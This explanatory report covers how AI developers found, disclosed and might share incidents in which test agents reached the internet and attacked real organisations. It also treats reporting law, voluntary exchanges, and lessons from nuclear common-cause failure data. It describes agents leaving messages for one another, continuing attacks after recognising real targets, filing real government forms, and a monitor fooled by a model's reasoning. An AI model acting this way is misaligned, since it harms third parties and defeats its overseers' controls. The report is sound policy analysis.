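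OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude, Anthropic's model, might have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day and later urged other developers to search their own records. On July 27 it told Irregular, which had built the tests, what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests. Anthropic's warning probably led Irregular to check its work for other clients. If so, OpenAI's disclosure led within eight days to the discovery of another incident involving OpenAI's own models.

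It is less clear what prompted the other discoveries. Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", but that doesn't establish that those reports prompted Meta to look. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running record of such incidents, Google disclosed its cases only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google's reason for not disclosing them earlier was that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

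By September the problem at Irregular was public, so other developers probably lost little by not hearing about it from Google. But they would have wanted to know that Gemini stopped, because some of Anthropic's models had not.

### Warnings that went unnoticed

Companies can only share what they have found and understood. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI rebuilt the affected software and resumed the tests. By July 8 the agents had reached the internet again, and they later ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).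 As with the first 737 MAX malfunction, the people deciding what to do next lacked the most important facts about the previous failure.

Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI to look through the records, also missed a set of test runs that turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic discovered the January incident only while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million records. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other cases as serious as the four already known. This is reassuring, but Claude was checking the behaviour of other Claude models, and similar models often miss the same problems.

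Anthropic also changed its mind about the causes. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued the task. The first account gave other developers reason to check their network connections, and the second gave them reason to test their models' judgement too.

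Anthropic has learned from other companies' incidents as well as its own. It built simulated tests that recreate elements of the break-ins, including one inspired by OpenAI's, without copying anything from OpenAI's models. In one of the tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

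### One contractor, four developers

Most of the break-ins had a common cause. Irregular built tests that were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. This error led to all four of Anthropic's incidents, Meta's, and the one that OpenAI learned about on July 29. Google's three break-ins also happened in a test that Irregular ran.

In some of these incidents, models from Anthropic and OpenAI each attacked a real organisation whose name or web address matched that of the fictional target. Meta's did the same, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The three developers may have used the same exercise, but the similarity doesn't prove it.

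Training their models separately did not protect the developers from an error by a contractor they all used. Someone looking for correlated failures only in the models' training data would have missed this connection.

Two other incidents looked similar but had different causes, so correcting Irregular's configuration would have prevented neither. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing agents to which it had deliberately given internet access, and they targeted real people and organisations. The institute's staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour.

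Once a model was on the internet, the remaining safeguard was its own judgement, which sometimes worked. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs, but kept attacking. Gemini stopped in all three of Google's cases. An internal Anthropic model also stopped, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the same test. It may have stopped by chance the first time, and three cases are too few to tell whether Gemini did too.

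### What public databases miss

The AI Incident Database contains more than 2,000 reports of harm, mostly from AI products in use. It does not track near misses or weaknesses that developers find during testing.

The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news coverage and uses AI to write the summaries. It has two entries for what appears to be the same Meta incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats the event as harmful because the model altered another company's systems, but according to OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. Anyone using the monitor to count incidents could count this one twice.

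News coverage is a poor source of near misses because journalists usually hear about an event only after it has affected someone. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, but points out that nobody publishes it when an agent probes a boundary and fails. Google's cases suggest that the problem extends to successful intrusions, since its model broke into three companies and the public heard nothing for four months.

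### How US agencies define an incident

In mid-October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test advanced agents. It uses the current administration's term for such systems, "super intelligence".

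The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent's significant "uninstructed" actions breach the limits its operator has set on the task, or undermine the measures that let humans oversee the agent. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page, the agencies would not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident.

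A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example that involved no hacking. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none. Hoefer considers this very close to a control incident. If a filter had blocked the submissions, the event would probably have been a near miss.

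The last three of the ten practices concern reporting:

- coordinate with affected parties
- notify the government
- share information publicly

The guidance also sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies, according to Hoefer. Under the guidance, developers should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause of an incident, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

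Of the reporting practices, the third would help other developers most, and it is voluntary like the rest. In October, however, a White House task force stated that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it appointed an official to design the process. The details are not yet settled. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

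### Two voluntary exchanges

The most ambitious proposal for pooling incidents is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on August 4.

Members would report when an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses. A company could not leave out an incident because its model believed it was in a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the proposed deadlines:

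| What a member would do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days |
| Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive adds that members would have 72 hours to notify customers.

NASA's reporting system for pilots inspired the plan. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software that connects a model to its tools to a flight recorder, because it can record everything the agent does. Such records would help investigators reconstruct an incident, but they might not alert anyone that one had happened. Anthropic had a record of its January break-in for seven months before anyone noticed it.

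In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues that SAFE lacks the neutral public body that aviation has in NASA, because SAFE's members would run the system themselves and governments could only observe. He also worries that the lessons might stay with members while everyone else repeats their mistakes. He proposes that, by default, reports stay confidential and the lessons be made public.

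SAFE is not yet operating. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a narrower exchange. Its members Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

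The Forum reports that this has led to concrete improvements, but it has not published evidence that outsiders could use to measure them. The exchange also seems to have played little part in the discoveries of July 2026. All four developers whose models broke into outside systems were members, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement prompted its search. The agreement might cover a dangerous capability that a break-in revealed, but a contractor's configuration error does not clearly fit any of the three categories.

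### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. The EU's duty is in its AI Act, and a Code of Practice describes how developers who sign it should report.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition as California | "Serious incident" |
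| Deadline | 15 days, with a shorter one for the most urgent cases | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state agency | The European AI Office |
| Duty to pass lessons to other developers | None | None | None |

The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to METR. Under the EU Code, developers must also send updates every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that includes the root cause and the chain of events (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The American laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so other developers would learn less from a report even if the state passed it on.

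The US laws also have a high threshold. In Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, two legal researchers examine whether the Hugging Face break-in met it. California, New York and Illinois all list four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. Three conditions must hold:

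- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents did get around restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task.
- It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. This was arguably true, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill inside a sealed environment.
- The event demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited.

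California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably fall even further short, because those models found an open connection and did not have to defeat any controls.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or what an incident implies about catastrophic risk, until somebody has investigated, and that a report is meant to start that investigation.

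Shorter reporting deadlines would also help less than they appear to. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew, so a 72-hour deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened that part.

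Other gaps concern who has to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that New York's law covers developers based on how much money and computing power went into training a model. A model that was cheap to train could fall outside the law even if it runs as an agent with access to bank accounts. Developers also can't see most of what goes wrong with models they publish for anyone to run, so the paper proposes that companies further along the supply chain report too.

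The state rules may not last. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would override the incident-reporting requirements in all three states.

### Seven changes and a dispute about near misses

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. The events of 2026 illustrate the case for each of them:

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI staff saw unauthorised internet access weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. |
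| Cover training, testing and internal use | The break-ins all happened during tests, not in customers' hands. |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | METR investigated at OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement with the companies. |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. |
| Specify which records developers must keep | Anthropic found its January incident in stored records. |
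| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked. |
| Require repair plans, check them, and share the lessons | Irregular's tests led to a break-in in January and to more in April and May. |

The last row is the best argument for shared learning. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in and warned Irregular's other clients, those clients could have checked their connections before the later incidents.

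The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* disagrees with the first recommendation. It argues that near misses usually belong in voluntary exchanges, because a broad legal duty to report would bury the important reports under minor ones. Experience in medicine supports this concern, as does Anthropic's search, in which the first filter flagged more than two million records for each serious incident.

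But a voluntary exchange gets nothing from a company that stays silent. A narrow legal duty to report could avoid most of the overload by covering only near misses that outsiders could check from the logs, such as an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly sealed test. OpenAI would then have had to report what its staff saw in May. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a similar mixture in 2024. Under its plan, companies would have to report defined incidents, voluntary reports would cover the rest, the public could also report, and an independent agency would investigate significant cases.

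On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would exchange reports of AI failures and near misses from governments and businesses. They would first agree on categories and on what to record, then test secure ways to share the reports. Including AI users as well as developers would fill a gap, because a bank or a hospital may notice failures that the developer never hears about. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised expert talks but set no timetable, and nobody has yet announced that the pilot will go ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

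### Reasons not to share

Legal liability is probably the biggest deterrent to sharing incident reports. A good report explains what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports and remove company names. That would work better for common near misses than for dramatic break-ins, because there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess which one had been broken into.

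Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and an account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it. But OpenAI published a useful lesson without revealing much. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on tasks they could not solve, and they looked for answers elsewhere. Any rival can check whether its own tests contain impossible tasks and whether its models can safely abandon them.

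Competition law is a concern because rivals who meet to discuss safety could also coordinate prices or release dates. The Forum handles this with legal rules about what members may exchange and how they may use it. A company can describe a failed test without revealing commercial plans, and it can avoid the problem almost entirely by publishing the description or sending it to a public body. A private exchange can also harm competition by denying smaller developers safety information that the largest ones have.

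Detailed reports might help attackers, since they describe weaknesses that can be exploited. The usual solution is to warn the owner of the vulnerable system before publishing. OpenAI reported a flaw to the maker of the software its agents had exploited, and SAFE's draft puts the confidential report before the public one. Anthropic initially released only one transcript, with some details removed, to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Other developers must wait longer for the full details, but they can check that a test has no internet connection without knowing how to reproduce the attack.

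Accascina's question, "safe for whom?", draws attention to the people harmed, whom a scheme can overlook if it treats incidents mainly as lessons for engineers. In one of Anthropic's cases, 15 real systems installed a malicious package that Claude had published, and their owners had not agreed to any of it. Both SAFE and the US agencies partly address this by asking developers to contact those affected. A warning lets people protect themselves, but it doesn't compensate them for damage already done.

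### Should reporting bring protection?

A safe harbour protects an organisation from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that regulation should include one, because developers hesitate to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours. SAFE offers no formal protection, and its supporters hope that the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats will be enough to get companies to report. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" on the draft, though agreeing to a draft is much easier for a company than reporting its own break-in.

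Justin Flores, replying to Accascina on CircleID, doubts that lawmakers would give AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, especially after that summer's run of disclosures. He also notes that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without a report from its pilot, while the public learned about the AI incidents only when companies chose to reveal them. This difference also weakens developers' incentive to report, because a pilot files partly in case the regulator finds out anyway, while a developer that expects nobody to discover its mistake has little reason to seek immunity. Limited immunity would therefore work best alongside independent inspections.

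The pilots' protection is also narrower than people in this debate often assume, because it excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. Under similar terms, a developer would be protected for an early warning like the one OpenAI's staff had in May, but not for a break-in that harmed another company. These limits would answer much of the objection that safe harbours excuse serious harm, and people who had suffered losses could still sue.

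A safe harbour might not have changed Google's decision, since it cited the lack of harm, not fear of lawsuits. As another incentive, IAPS suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. This would give them a reason to report even when they saw no legal risk, though someone would still have to judge whether they were withholding anything.

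### Would shared fixes make the models alike?

These schemes barely address the possibility that sharing could make developers' systems fail together. GovAI's recommendations, the US agencies' ten practices and Singapore's proposal include no measure to prevent it. The Linux Foundation's announcement and the Forum's brief present shared safeguards as a benefit and do not discuss this risk.

This omission is minor for most of what the laws and the US guidance cover, because they deal in written reports, which leave each developer to design its own fix. The two voluntary exchanges go further. SAFE could publish reusable tests, rules for detecting misbehaviour and reference configurations, which are ready-made settings for others to copy. A reference configuration is a finished fix, so any mistake in it would spread to everyone who adopted it. CrowdStrike, one of the companies behind the draft,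 experienced this danger in its 2024 outage.

The Forum's members may use what they share to generate artificial training examples that correct known safety gaps. If all six companies trained on examples derived from the same collection of jailbreaks, each model would probably resist those jailbreaks better, but all of them might remain weak against any kind that the collection lacked. Nobody has measured whether this has happened, and the models may already be so similar that sharing examples would make little difference.

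Anthropic's own monitoring shows how a copied safeguard could fail. The company tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught its three main incidents. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Anthropic's separate system for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A developer that copied only the monitors that read reasoning would be open to the same failure.

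Irregular, whose error affected several developers at once, is writing new standards for safe testing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If all its clients follow the standards, they should avoid repeating that error, but any mistake in the standards will also affect all of them.

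## How can systems share lessons and still fail separately?

Nuclear plant operators pool information about incidents to stop backups from failing together. A plant has several pumps, valves or generators for each important safety job, so one broken part rarely matters, but a single cause can disable the whole set. At one plant, dust from sandblasting outside the building got into the air supply of the emergency diesel generators and damaged all of them. The industry has spent decades finding and preventing such failures, and some of its methods could work for systems that learn from data.

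### A pool of common causes

Several countries founded the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) in 1994. Nine countries now take part, including the United States, France, Germany and Japan. They operate 202 reactors, about 48% of the world's total, according to *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026). The shared budget is only €155,000 a year, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, but each country also pays for the work on its own data.

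No single country has enough of these failures to study them properly. ICDE measures experience in group-years, where one group-year is a set of similar components, such as a plant's emergency generators, observed for a year. The database holds 209,430 group-years and 2,197 events, or about one event per group per century. Every component in the group failed together in only 173 of those events, or about one per 1,200 group-years. At that rate, a country with 100 groups would have one such failure about every 12 years on average. Many of the other events resemble near misses, because analysts also record cases where a shared cause only weakened the components.

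For each event, analysts record the root cause and the "coupling factor", meaning whatever exposed several components to that cause, such as a shared design, procedure or location. They also record the state of each component, how close together in time the failures were, how staff discovered the problem and what the plant changed afterwards. The database also counts failures of single components, which analysts need to work out what share of all failures have a common cause.

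Only organisations that contribute data can read the database, and their access depends on how complete their data is rather than how much they submit, so they have no reason to add trivial events. A country that submits all its experience with diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 can read everyone else's for those years, even if it has few reactors. The public reports describe causes and defences but leave out plant names and dates.

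The pool has revealed patterns that no country could have found alone. Almost 60% of the complete failures involved human failure, such as a bad procedure or poor maintenance, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2025). At one plant, staff replaced both instruments that measured the level in a tank but did not update the calibration procedure, so neither could monitor the tank correctly. The routine test only simulated a falling level, so it missed the problem that draining the tank would have revealed.

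Five of the database's ten events in digital control systems were complete failures, compared with 8% of events overall. Ten events are too few to establish a rate, but identical software could produce this pattern.

Some evidence suggests that shared lessons prevent joint failures. In several cases, experience from other reactors or earlier events helped staff find a hidden fault that ordinary tests had missed, before it disabled every component. Nobody has measured how many failures this has prevented. The reported frequency fell from about 0.015 to 0.010 events per group-year between the 2025 and 2026 accounts, but countries keep adding past experience to the database, so the drop may not reflect a change in safety.

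ICDE is also slow. It usually takes up to two years to agree on how to record a new type of component and start exchanging data, then another two to four years to publish a report. Pumps change little in that time, but a company may replace its driving software dozens of times.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers often describe the risk of common-cause failure with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable an identical component. Suppose two identical pumps each fail on one demand in 1,000, and β is 0.1. In a million demands, the first pump fails 1,000 times, and 100 of those failures also disable the second. Both pumps therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in a million if they failed independently.

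The full formula also includes occasions when the two pumps fail on the same demand by coincidence:

P(both fail) = βp + (1 − β)²p²

where p is the probability that one pump fails. In the example, the second term adds less than one failure per million demands.

Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, applies the same formula to pairs of separately written programs. It limits how much a backup can achieve. If β is 0.1:

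| Probability that one system fails | Probability that both fail | Reduction from adding a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 5.5-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 9.3-fold |
| 0.001 | 0.00010 | 9.9-fold |
| 0.0001 | 0.000010 | 10-fold |

If β is 0.1, a backup can reduce failures at most tenfold, however reliable the systems are. Bishop compared this prediction with earlier experiments on a large collection of programs from a programming contest. As the programs improved, the benefit of adding a second one grew, then levelled off at about 100-fold, which corresponds to a β of about 0.01. Contest programs are small, so larger systems could have a very different β.

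Under this formula, the joint failure probability is approximately β times p, so pooling reduces it only if it cuts p by a larger factor than it raises β. If pooling halves p and doubles β, each system fails half as often, but the joint risk stays about the same.

A single β can mislead for software, whose failures depend on the input. A driving system and its backup might have a β of 0.05 in clear weather and 0.6 in a snowstorm. An engineer who measured β only in clear weather would badly overestimate how much the backup helps in snow.

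### From reactors to learned systems

Nuclear plants use three main defences against common causes, and each has a possible equivalent for systems that learn from data:

| Nuclear defence | What it prevents | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Different designs | One design flaw disabling every component | Different training data, base models and suppliers |
| Physical separation | One fire, flood or blocked water intake reaching every component | Separate sensors, computers, networks and support staff |
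| Staggered testing and maintenance | Staff repeating one mistake on every component before anyone notices | Updating or retraining the systems at different times |

Using different designs helps systems fail separately only if the differences extend to their parts and suppliers. ICDE found 25 events in which one cause affected, or could have affected, more than one safety system. These made up only about 2% of the complete failures, but they show that even quite different systems sometimes fail together. One reason is that different machines can contain the same small part, such as a type of circuit breaker. To look for similar connections between AI systems, an operator would need a list of what went into each one, including the base model, the data suppliers and the contractors who labelled and tested it. Several AI developers that had trained their models separately had break-ins with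 the same cause because they used the same testing contractor.

Physical separation is probably the easiest defence to transfer, because it concerns equipment and people rather than what a model has learned. Reactors at one site often share a water intake, so debris or marine life can affect them all. Waymo's cars had a similar weakness in San Francisco, where they all waited for the same remote workers. But separation doesn't help when the input is misleading, such as when two cameras with separate computers and power supplies record the same confusing road sign.

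Operators can vary the maintenance staff as well as the dates. Components in a group usually have the same maintenance procedure and often the same staff, so one misunderstanding can disable them all. Chatri and colleagues suggest that using different staff can be an effective defence. For AI systems, the equivalent would be to have one team label the data and run the evaluations for the main system, and another team do so for its backup.

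### Share hazards and tests, but not repairs

Developers can share descriptions of hazards and tests while each designs its own fix, as members of the Safety Pool scenario database can. Common tests could leave every system with the same untested weaknesses, but Bishop's model suggests that this would be harmful rather than disastrous.

Suppose that two programs have 100 faults each, ten of which are in both. Each team then removes half of its program's faults by testing:

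| | Faults in each program | Faults in both | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| After both teams run the same tests | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| After the teams run unrelated tests | 50 | 2.5 on average | 5% |

If both teams run the same tests and these find half of the shared faults, the other half remain in both programs. With unrelated tests that are equally effective, a shared fault remains in both programs only if both teams miss it, which happens a quarter of the time. Sharing tests is therefore better than not testing, but adding different tests is better still.

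This result assumes that tests find widespread mistakes as easily as unusual ones. If tests mainly remove unusual mistakes, most remaining faults will be ones that many developers make, and systems will have a larger share of their faults in common. A pool can counter this by prioritizing hazards on which several companies' systems have failed. No single company could identify those hazards from its own records.

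Some tests inherently reduce diversity. In back-to-back testing, engineers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate whenever the answers differ. This finds mistakes that only one program makes, but not those that lead both to the same wrong answer. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives it as an example of a test that makes each program more reliable but reduces diversity. Joint failures don't increase, but they become a larger share of the remaining failures.

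The main drawback of separate repairs is that every company has to diagnose and fix the problem itself. A small developer might take months, leaving a known hazard in its system. If a fault is already injuring people, a well-tested common repair is probably better than several slow ones, and companies can replace it with their own later. The case for separate repairs is also mostly theoretical, since nobody has compared companies that shared only information about hazards with companies that shared finished fixes.

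### Keep some incidents out of training

A pool is a poor test of systems that have already trained on everything in it, so its managers could hold some incidents back.

When the managers of a shared pool hold back some recordings for testing, it matters which ones they choose. Suppose a pool has 50 recordings of cars encountering flooded roads. If the managers hold back ten, they can test whether a system trained on the other 40 recognises a flood it has not seen. To test how it handles an unfamiliar hazard, they would have to hold back all 50, which would leave the systems less prepared for floods.

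One compromise is to hold back each new kind of incident, run every participating system on it, and then release it for training. The delay could be short, because simulating a recorded event takes much less time than retraining a system. However, companies would have to let the managers test their software, which they may resist for the same reasons they keep near misses private.

A held-out test also becomes less useful over time. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI systems that write, protect and attack software, Ghanem (2026) warns that anyone who learns the contents of a test set can optimise against it. Managers would therefore have to keep the test incidents confidential and replace them regularly.

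### Release updates in stages

An update can introduce a common cause of failure, even when it is meant to remove one. ICDE studied 53 events that followed modifications to plants. About 22% were complete failures, compared with roughly 10% of all events. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends that plants avoid modifying all redundant components at the same time, so that staff have a chance to find a mistake before repeating it.

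This evidence supports staged release but doesn't prove it works. The 22% is only about a dozen events. The study also covered only modifications that caused trouble, so it can't show how often modifications go wrong or how many failures staggering prevented.

When one automated system backs up another, staging means updating them at different times. In a fleet, the operator can update a few machines, watch them, and then update the rest. Ghanem recommends this for AI-written software patches, along with automatic rollback.

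If a new fault rarely causes visible failures, a rollout stage needs more cars or more days to catch it. Suppose a faulty update causes an average of one visible failure per 10,000 car-days. A company that tries it on 100 cars for a week has a 7% chance of seeing the fault. With 1,000 cars for 30 days, the chance is 95%.

Some faults stay hidden for much longer. ICDE examined 51 complete failures that people had caused before anyone needed the equipment, for example by setting instruments wrongly. In about 55% of them, the mistake had gone unnoticed for months or an unknown time, and some were discovered only when the plant needed the equipment. A trial of a few weeks would probably miss such faults, so staging can't replace tests under rare conditions. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Topical Report* on these events adds that studies of human error typically leave many such connections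 out of their models.

Delaying an update leaves the remaining machines exposed to the fault it was meant to fix, as with CrowdStrike's threat information. A long trial makes sense for a large update that corrects a rare fault, but an urgent fault may justify a much shorter trial.

### Require a different kind of backup

A regulator or customer could require the backup to use different data or come from a different supplier. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may have in common:

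- training data
- the model's ancestry, such as a shared base model
- the training procedure and the company that carried it out
- software tools and instructions
- the method of checking, which may be a learned model, fixed rules or a mathematical proof
- what the system checks against, such as its own expectations or a written specification

Choosing another company changes the third item and part of the second. The two companies may still have trained their models on much of the same public data. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. A rule that only requires two suppliers could therefore add a lot of cost and little protection.

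A backup that does not learn from data is likely to differ more. For example, a program could brake whenever lidar detects a solid object within the car's stopping distance. It would not need to recognise the object, so it could stop for an overturned lorry even if no training set contained one. Ghanem notes that such tools are limited by what they cover, not by a lack of independence. The braking program could not read a red light, and it might brake for a harmless object.

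Training a second model on the same data is a much weaker safeguard, because it helps only with failures that depend on random choices during training. If a model gets an input wrong in 20% of training runs, and the runs are independent, three models will all get it wrong only 0.8% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that joint failures shrink in this way for "replicable" training methods, which almost always produce the same model from different samples of data if the random choices stay the same. With such a method, new random choices can produce different models from a single dataset.

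If the data contains no example of a hazard, the developer needs more recordings. When one recording in 1,000 shows the hazard, a developer needs about 4,600 recordings to reduce the chance of having no example to 1%, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1%. A company that wants protection against unknown rare hazards should therefore spend money on new sources of data before training more models on the old data.

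The same question arises for the methods that developers use to make AI models behave safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines seven methods and seven conditions under which they might fail. Four of the methods are:

- human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers
- AI feedback, which uses another model's ratings
- debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge
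- representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns inside a model linked to traits such as honesty

| Could the method fail if... | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance? | No | No | Unclear | No |
| models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
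| models learn to deceive early in training? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI models collude? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| narrow training causes bad behaviour in many areas? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| judging an answer is about as hard as producing it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human and AI feedback share five weaknesses, so a developer that uses both gets less protection than the number of methods suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only one of the five. The paper therefore calls for more research on combining them, although it is not yet clear whether debate works in practice.

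These entries are judgements by the researchers, who describe their analysis as exploratory. The table also shows only whether a method could fail under a condition, not how often. Two methods that share one frequent failure condition could fail together more often than two that share five rare ones.

### Measure joint failures before relying on a backup

The surest way to find out whether two systems fail separately is to test them together. For an AI system that checks another's work, Ghanem proposes the ratio

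ρ = (share of the first system's own faults that the checker misses) ÷ (share of faults from other sources that the checker misses)

Suppose one model writes faulty code 5% of the time, and a second model checks it. The checker misses 10% of faults that people planted, but 30% of the first model's faults. The ratio of these miss rates, ρ, is 3, and 1.5% of the code contains a fault that gets past the checker, instead of the 0.5% expected if the two models failed independently. If ρ were 1, the checker would be no worse at finding the first model's faults than the planted ones.

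Two models may be independent for one kind of fault and closely correlated for another, so Ghanem recommends measuring ρ separately for each kind, and again whenever either model changes. Ghanem has proposed these tests but not run them. The paper's central claim, that models from one family share blind spots when they write, defend and attack software, is still a hypothesis. It would be wrong if ρ for such models were indistinguishable from 1.

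An engineer needs to know how often the backup fails when the main system has failed. Testing both systems on random inputs is a slow way to measure this. If β is 0.1 and each system fails once in 1,000 trials, 100,000 trials would produce only about ten joint failures.

Pooled incidents offer a quicker way to estimate the probability that a backup fails when the main system has failed. For example, an engineer can collect 100 events in which the main system failed and run the backup on a reconstruction of each. If the backup fails on ten, the best estimate of that probability is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 18%. A cautious engineer would use 18% when calculating how much protection the backup gives.

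This shortcut works only if the backup has not trained on those events, which is another reason to hold some incidents back. The events must also resemble future failures. A pool with few snowstorms can't show how the backup performs in snow, and the main system's undetected failures won't be in the pool.

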